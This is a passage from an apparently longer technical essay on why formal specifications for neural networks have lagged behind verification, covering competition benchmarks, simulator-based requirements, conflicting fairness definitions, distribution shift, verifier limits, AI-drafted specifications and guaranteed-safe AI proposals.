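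Language models that do the translation make mistakes too. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. CaMeLoT lets the model choose only from ten kinds of requirement, such as "*b* only after *a*", and ordinary code then turns the choice into a logical formula. This rules out malformed formulas, but the model can still choose the wrong requirement.

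## Why specification has lagged behind testing and verification

In 2018, Seshia and colleagues were surprised at how little had been written about formal specification for neural networks, given the growing interest in verifying them. Kawamoto made the same point in 2019. In 2025, *The CAISAR Platform* described a field still centred on local robustness. None of these writers supported the claim with a count, and all were introducing work on specification, which gave them a reason to see a gap.

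The 2026 verification competition offers a rough check. Ladner and colleagues describe nearly all of the 24 sets of tasks in its main track, which sort as follows:

| What the tasks require | Sets | Tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| A correct or unchanged answer near one given input | 11 | 2,227 |
| Something else about an application, such as collision advice or the limits of a power grid | 7 | 622 |
| A mixture of these | 2 | 182 |
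| Artificial requirements | 3 | 192 |
| No description | 1 | 150 |

Two thirds of the tasks test robustness around a given input. One large set accounts for 1,080 of them, and without it the share is about half. None of the described sets concerns a probability or an average over a population. The competition covers only verification, so these figures do not show which requirements testers or fairness auditors write down.

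The range of requirements is wider than in 2018. One benchmark set requires a safety condition to hold in every state a controlled system can be in, instead of only near a few examples. Another includes networks that estimate how many records a database search will return, and requires a larger estimate for a larger input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets in the previous year's main track. Part of the increase to 24 came from moving older sets up from the secondary track, so the increase overstates the number of new requirements.

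### People train networks for tasks they cannot define

Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how anyone would specify "a car". Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, consider the requirement that a self-driving car avoid all pedestrians. Stating it for camera images takes a formula that identifies which images contain pedestrians and where they are, and anyone who had that formula would not need the network.

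This seems right about complete specifications of perception, but it does not rule out partial specifications or requirements that only compare a model's outputs with each other, such as monotonicity.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also propose a way round it. Many car makers train and test on simulated images, and a simulator starts from an explicit description of the scene. Write *s* for the description, *g*(*s*) for the image that the simulator draws from it, and *f* for the network. The requirement can then be about *s*, where pedestrians have coordinates:

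∀*s*: ‖*s* − *f*(*g*(*s*))‖ ≤ ε

The network must recover the description from the image with an error of at most ε. A separate proof must then show that the software that makes the driving decisions tolerates errors up to ε. If the traffic rules change, only the second proof has to be redone.

Their experiment used images of at most 7 by 7 pixels, in which each obstacle was one white pixel. The network had to order a change of direction if there was an obstacle in the bottom half. At the largest size, a general-purpose solver took 434 seconds to prove that the network never missed such an obstacle, and three other solvers failed to finish within an hour. The simulator could produce only 19,650 different images of that size, so running the network on all of them would have been a faster way to verify it. The example also avoids the difficulty of defining an obstacle exactly, because every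 obstacle is a white pixel.

Later work uses a trained network as the simulator. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition combines a network that generates the view from a taxiing aircraft with one that steers the aircraft. The inputs are the distance from the centre line, the error in heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The steering must stay close to a linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 tasks.

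However, a proof of this kind covers only images the simulator can generate. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal accident in which a partly self-driving car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A proof would have covered that case only if somebody had built a simulator that could generate such an image. They ask for simulated images that are realistic and sufficiently diverse, but there is no formula for either condition.

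Scenic, a programming language that Seshia presents, helps with the second condition. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, such as streets with a badly parked car, and a simulator turns each sampled scene into a picture or video. Critics can read the program and point out what is missing.

Another approach starts from the requirement on the whole car. Seshia replaces the vision network with a simpler function, uses it to find situations where a wrong answer would matter, and then searches those situations for images that fool the real network. With a standard image classifier in the braking car, the search found one harmless mistake and one hazardous one. This gives developers a reason to care about particular errors, but it still does not define what counts as a car.

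*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts properties from the network itself. The tool runs the network on many examples, records which neurons in an inner layer are on, and fits a decision tree that predicts the output from this pattern. Each branch of the tree becomes a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output is 2". In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one such rule held for all 917 training images that matched it. On held-out images it was right 94.7% of the time, but it covered only about 18% of the twos.

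The tool can then try to prove a rule, starting with a region around all the matching examples. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, until only a single example is left. That last step always succeeds, so the size of the proved region matters a great deal.

A more basic problem is that these rules describe what the network does, which may not be what it should do. If a network has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a rule extracted from it could include that reliance on water. The rules are still useful for explaining a network or monitoring it in use, but a person has to decide whether the behaviour they describe is acceptable.

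### Scores already do part of the job

Machine learning developers already have a numerical score to improve, so they may see no need to write a separate specification. Seshia contrasts yes-or-no requirements, which are easier to combine and fit the tools of formal methods, with numerical scores, which are more flexible and fit optimisation.

The trouble is that models with identical scores can differ on a requirement that matters. Compare the lending model from the invented data with a second model for the same 1,000 applicants:

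| | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved in group A | 300 | 250 |
| of whom would repay | 270 | 240 |
| Approved in group B | 200 | 250 |
| of whom would repay | 180 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 0 points |

A bank could not use accuracy, precision and recall to choose between these models, even though one badly breaks the similar-rates rule and the other satisfies it exactly.

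The bank could add the gap to its list of scores. A score with a threshold is an exact requirement, and an analyst can compute an approval rate in a few lines of Python without knowing formal logic. I think this is a good reason not to use a specification language for simple statistical requirements. The reason is weaker when a requirement combines an average with a "for all", as robust precision does, because the script must then search for the worst case, and different programmers will write different searches.

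### Tools and competitions favour what they can read

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field has treated language support as secondary to efficient algorithms and tools. The competition's rules probably reinforce this priority. A set of tasks enters the main track only if at least half of the participants who submit tools vote for it, and they have little reason to vote for tasks their tools cannot read.

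The people who propose tasks also adapt them to the tools. In the aircraft example, the requirement relates the output to the input, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express, so the proposers changed the network to pass its inputs through to the output. For the power grid, they needed sines and cosines, which the format lacked, so they built the physical equations into the network.

A third case is more troubling. Some databases find records using a tree of small networks, where the first network chooses which one to run next. This selection step was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the proposers trained one larger network for the competition to replace the tree. Any proof is therefore about the replacement rather than the tree that databases use.

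A better specification language has brought some new requirements, which suggests that the old language was part of the problem. Roy and colleagues designed VNN-LIB 2.0 to allow several networks in one query, among other things. In 2026, every benchmark set in the main track came in both the old and new versions of the language, and four sets in the secondary track came only in the new one. Two of those four, "monotonic ACAS Xu" and "isomorphic ACAS Xu", have names that suggest they compare runs or networks. Tools found violations in all 50 tasks of the monotonic set. In the isomorphic set, the winning tool proved 46 tasks and refuted four.

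But only two to five of the 13 tools solved any tasks in each of these four sets. The competition also cannot have caused the original gap, since it began in 2020, two years after Seshia and colleagues pointed it out. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, an earlier cause is that local robustness makes sense even for images and text, where people struggle to specify anything else. Developers built the tools around that requirement, and the tools then made it harder to specify others.

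### Nobody knows next year's applicants

A statistical requirement is true or false only for a given distribution of inputs, and a bank, for example, does not know who will apply for a loan next year. Seshia and colleagues point out that many theoretical guarantees in machine learning assume that a model will meet the same distribution in use as in training. A specification language has to be probabilistic to express this assumption.

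Having to assume a data distribution is a weaker reason for not writing specifications than it seems. Anyone who reports accuracy on a test set and expects the model to do as well in use already makes an assumption about the distribution, and that assumption is no safer when it is left unwritten.

A specification can also cover a range of distributions, much as Kawamoto's robustness formulas cover all nearby datasets. If each group's population changes by at most *d* in total variation, its approval rate changes by at most *d*, so the gap between the groups grows by at most 2*d*. With a *d* of 0.01, a gap of three points today will be at most five points next year. With a *d* of 0.03, even a model with no gap today could have a gap of six points, so the bank cannot guarantee the five-point limit this way.

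The bank cannot prove that *d* will be small, so it has to assume it, just as the engineers assume that there are no cyclists on the road. But human populations are usually harder to describe than roads, so a bank that has written down its assumption should keep checking it against the people who apply.

### Verifiers cannot handle the largest models

Few people may want a precise specification for a model if no tool can prove that the model meets it. Tools are far from being able to do this for large language models, which are transformers with billions of parameters. The 2026 competition reused two transformers from 2023 that classify small photographs. Their developers had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and they classified only about 60% of test pictures correctly.

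Even on these small models, the results are hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the overall winner reported 123. The proposers had removed most of the images that had counterexamples, so the set is a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct.

Network size alone does not determine whether verification succeeds. In another set, which uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the winner proved all 18 tasks, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

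The competition's largest set, safeNLP, shows how researchers work around the problem for language. It requires, among other things, that a chatbot recognise when somebody asks whether it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The specification requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in a box drawn around the lists for a sentence and its reworded versions. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

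The verifier examines only the small network after the language model. The box may also contain points that no sentence produces, so a violation may not correspond to anything a user could type. A new rewording may fall outside the box.

A specification can be useful without a proof that the system meets it, though. Chip designers routinely check temporal-logic formulas during simulation, and also use formal specifications to define which situations their tests must cover. Seshia and colleagues suggest doing the same for neural networks. NOMOS found violations of most of the properties its developers wrote, without proving anything. Differentiable logics use formulas in training.

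### People disagree about what they want

Seshia and colleagues note that researchers define fairness in many ways. Besides the individual and group versions, counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if, say, their gender had been different. Checking this requires a causal model of what else about that person would have been different.

Some of these definitions cannot hold at the same time. The first of the two lending models satisfies sufficiency but not demographic parity. The second satisfies demographic parity but not sufficiency, because 96% of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 84% in group B. Among rejected applicants, 36% in group A and 24% in group B would repay.

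No model can satisfy both requirements on this data. Let *a* be the approval rate in a group, *u* the share of approved applicants who would repay, and *v* the share of rejected applicants who would repay. The share of the whole group who would repay is then

*r* = *a* · *u* + (1 − *a*) · *v*

Demographic parity makes *a* equal in both groups, and sufficiency makes *u* and *v* equal, so *r* would have to be equal too. But *r* is 66% in group A and 54% in group B. Small tolerances don't resolve the conflict. If *a*, *u* and *v* may each differ by five points between the groups, *r* can differ by at most ten points, but it differs by twelve.

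This may make companies reluctant to write a formal specification, because once a company chooses one definition, critics can see which others it has given up. But it seems to me a reason to write one. If the bank's policy said only "fair", the bank could promise both kinds of equality without noticing that it cannot deliver both.

Disagreement about requirements also explains only part of the gap. Everyone agrees that a car should not hit pedestrians, but that requirement is very hard to write for a camera image.

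### Could AI systems write the specifications?

AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, while the winner settled 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The competition could judge Vibecheck because a right answer has an exact definition. The organisers check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. Checking a report that a requirement holds is harder, but one set of problems has known answers, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply machine-checkable proofs.

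No program can check whether a formal specification captures what people intended, which may be why AI systems have been worse at specification than at testing and verification. In the study of software issues by Ma and colleagues, little more than half of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote passed an audit. That study covers ordinary programs. Requirements on learned models are often shorter, which should make them easier to draft, but a short formula can still be wrong.

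An AI system could help people find such mistakes by translating a formula back into cases. Suppose a draft of the more-income rule omits the condition that the two applications are otherwise identical. The system could show the bank two applicants, one with slightly more income than the other and ten times the debt, and explain that the draft requires the model to approve the first whenever it approves the second. A lending officer who cannot read logic would spot the problem immediately. The system could also point out that a model that denies everybody satisfies the draft.

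If an AI system decided which pictures contain a pedestrian, the specification would be exact only relative to that learned model, just as StatEL's formulas are exact only relative to a human oracle. Using an AI system would be cheaper than asking people, but if it and the model being checked both overlooked the white truck, the mistake would satisfy the specification.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems around formal guarantees from the start. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such a system by three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

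The proposal's world model only has to describe what matters for the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. The proposal can also use several world models or specifications, with probabilities attached, to allow for uncertainty about what people want.

The approach works on a small scale. Daggitt and colleagues' verification of a car in a crosswind has all three components: equations for the car and the wind, the requirement that the car stay on the road, and a proof.

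Nobody can write such equations for most of the settings where people want to use AI. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore proposes that agents learn world models that support both formal analysis and prediction. An agent would refine its model as it gains experience, and detect and correct departures from its specification. The proposal cites research in which a learned model's error is measurable.

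If the model's probabilities for the next step are within a total variation distance of η of the true ones in every situation, its probability for any event over *T* steps can be wrong by up to *T* · η. Suppose a verifier proves that, under the model, the chance of harm over 1,000 steps is at most one in a million. If η is 0.0001, the real chance could still be about 10%. Keeping the error to at most one in a million would require an η of at most one in a billion.

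This is a worst case, and errors will often partly cancel out. But developers usually average prediction error over situations they have data for, whereas the guarantee needs a limit on the error in every situation the agent might reach. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action, and can persist when the system updates itself.

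Sceptics have a second argument, which would hold even with a better world model. For a car, "stays on the road" is a condition on coordinates. For an assistant that advises millions of people, somebody would have to define harm, which raises the same problem as defining a dog, but with much higher stakes and less agreement about the examples. I find this the stronger objection. Proponents still have a good case for aircraft, power grids and other systems where engineers already have the equations, but a much weaker one for general-purpose AI.

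### Which explanations carry the most weight

In 2025 and 2026, researchers produced several languages for writing formal rules for language-model agents, even though these agents run on models far too large for any verifier, nobody knows the distribution of requests they will receive, and people disagree about how they should behave. This suggests that specification depends less on solving these problems than on having a vocabulary in which to write rules. Rules for agents can refer to "cancel" or "recipient", and rules for ACAS Xu can refer to distances and angles, but image classifiers lack such a vocabulary.

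The lack of exact terms for what the input means therefore seems to be the main reason so few requirements on perception exist. Tool conventions are the second reason, since new kinds of tasks appeared within a year of a better format. Model size explains the shortage of proofs much better than it explains the shortage of specifications.

Requirements on populations have probably been neglected mainly because a short script seems to be enough to check them. The mainstream verification formats also have no symbol for probability, which keeps such requirements out of the competition. Vocabulary is not the problem, since the bank's data already have columns for group, income and decision.

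A script that compares two of a bank's approval rates with a limit is often enough, but it gives the same result for the same gap whether the rates come from 200 applicants or 200,000. It also doesn't record which population the result is meant to apply to, or whether the analyst kept adding data until the model passed. The bank can fix all of this without adopting a new logic by writing down the population, the limit and the permitted risk of error before the test.
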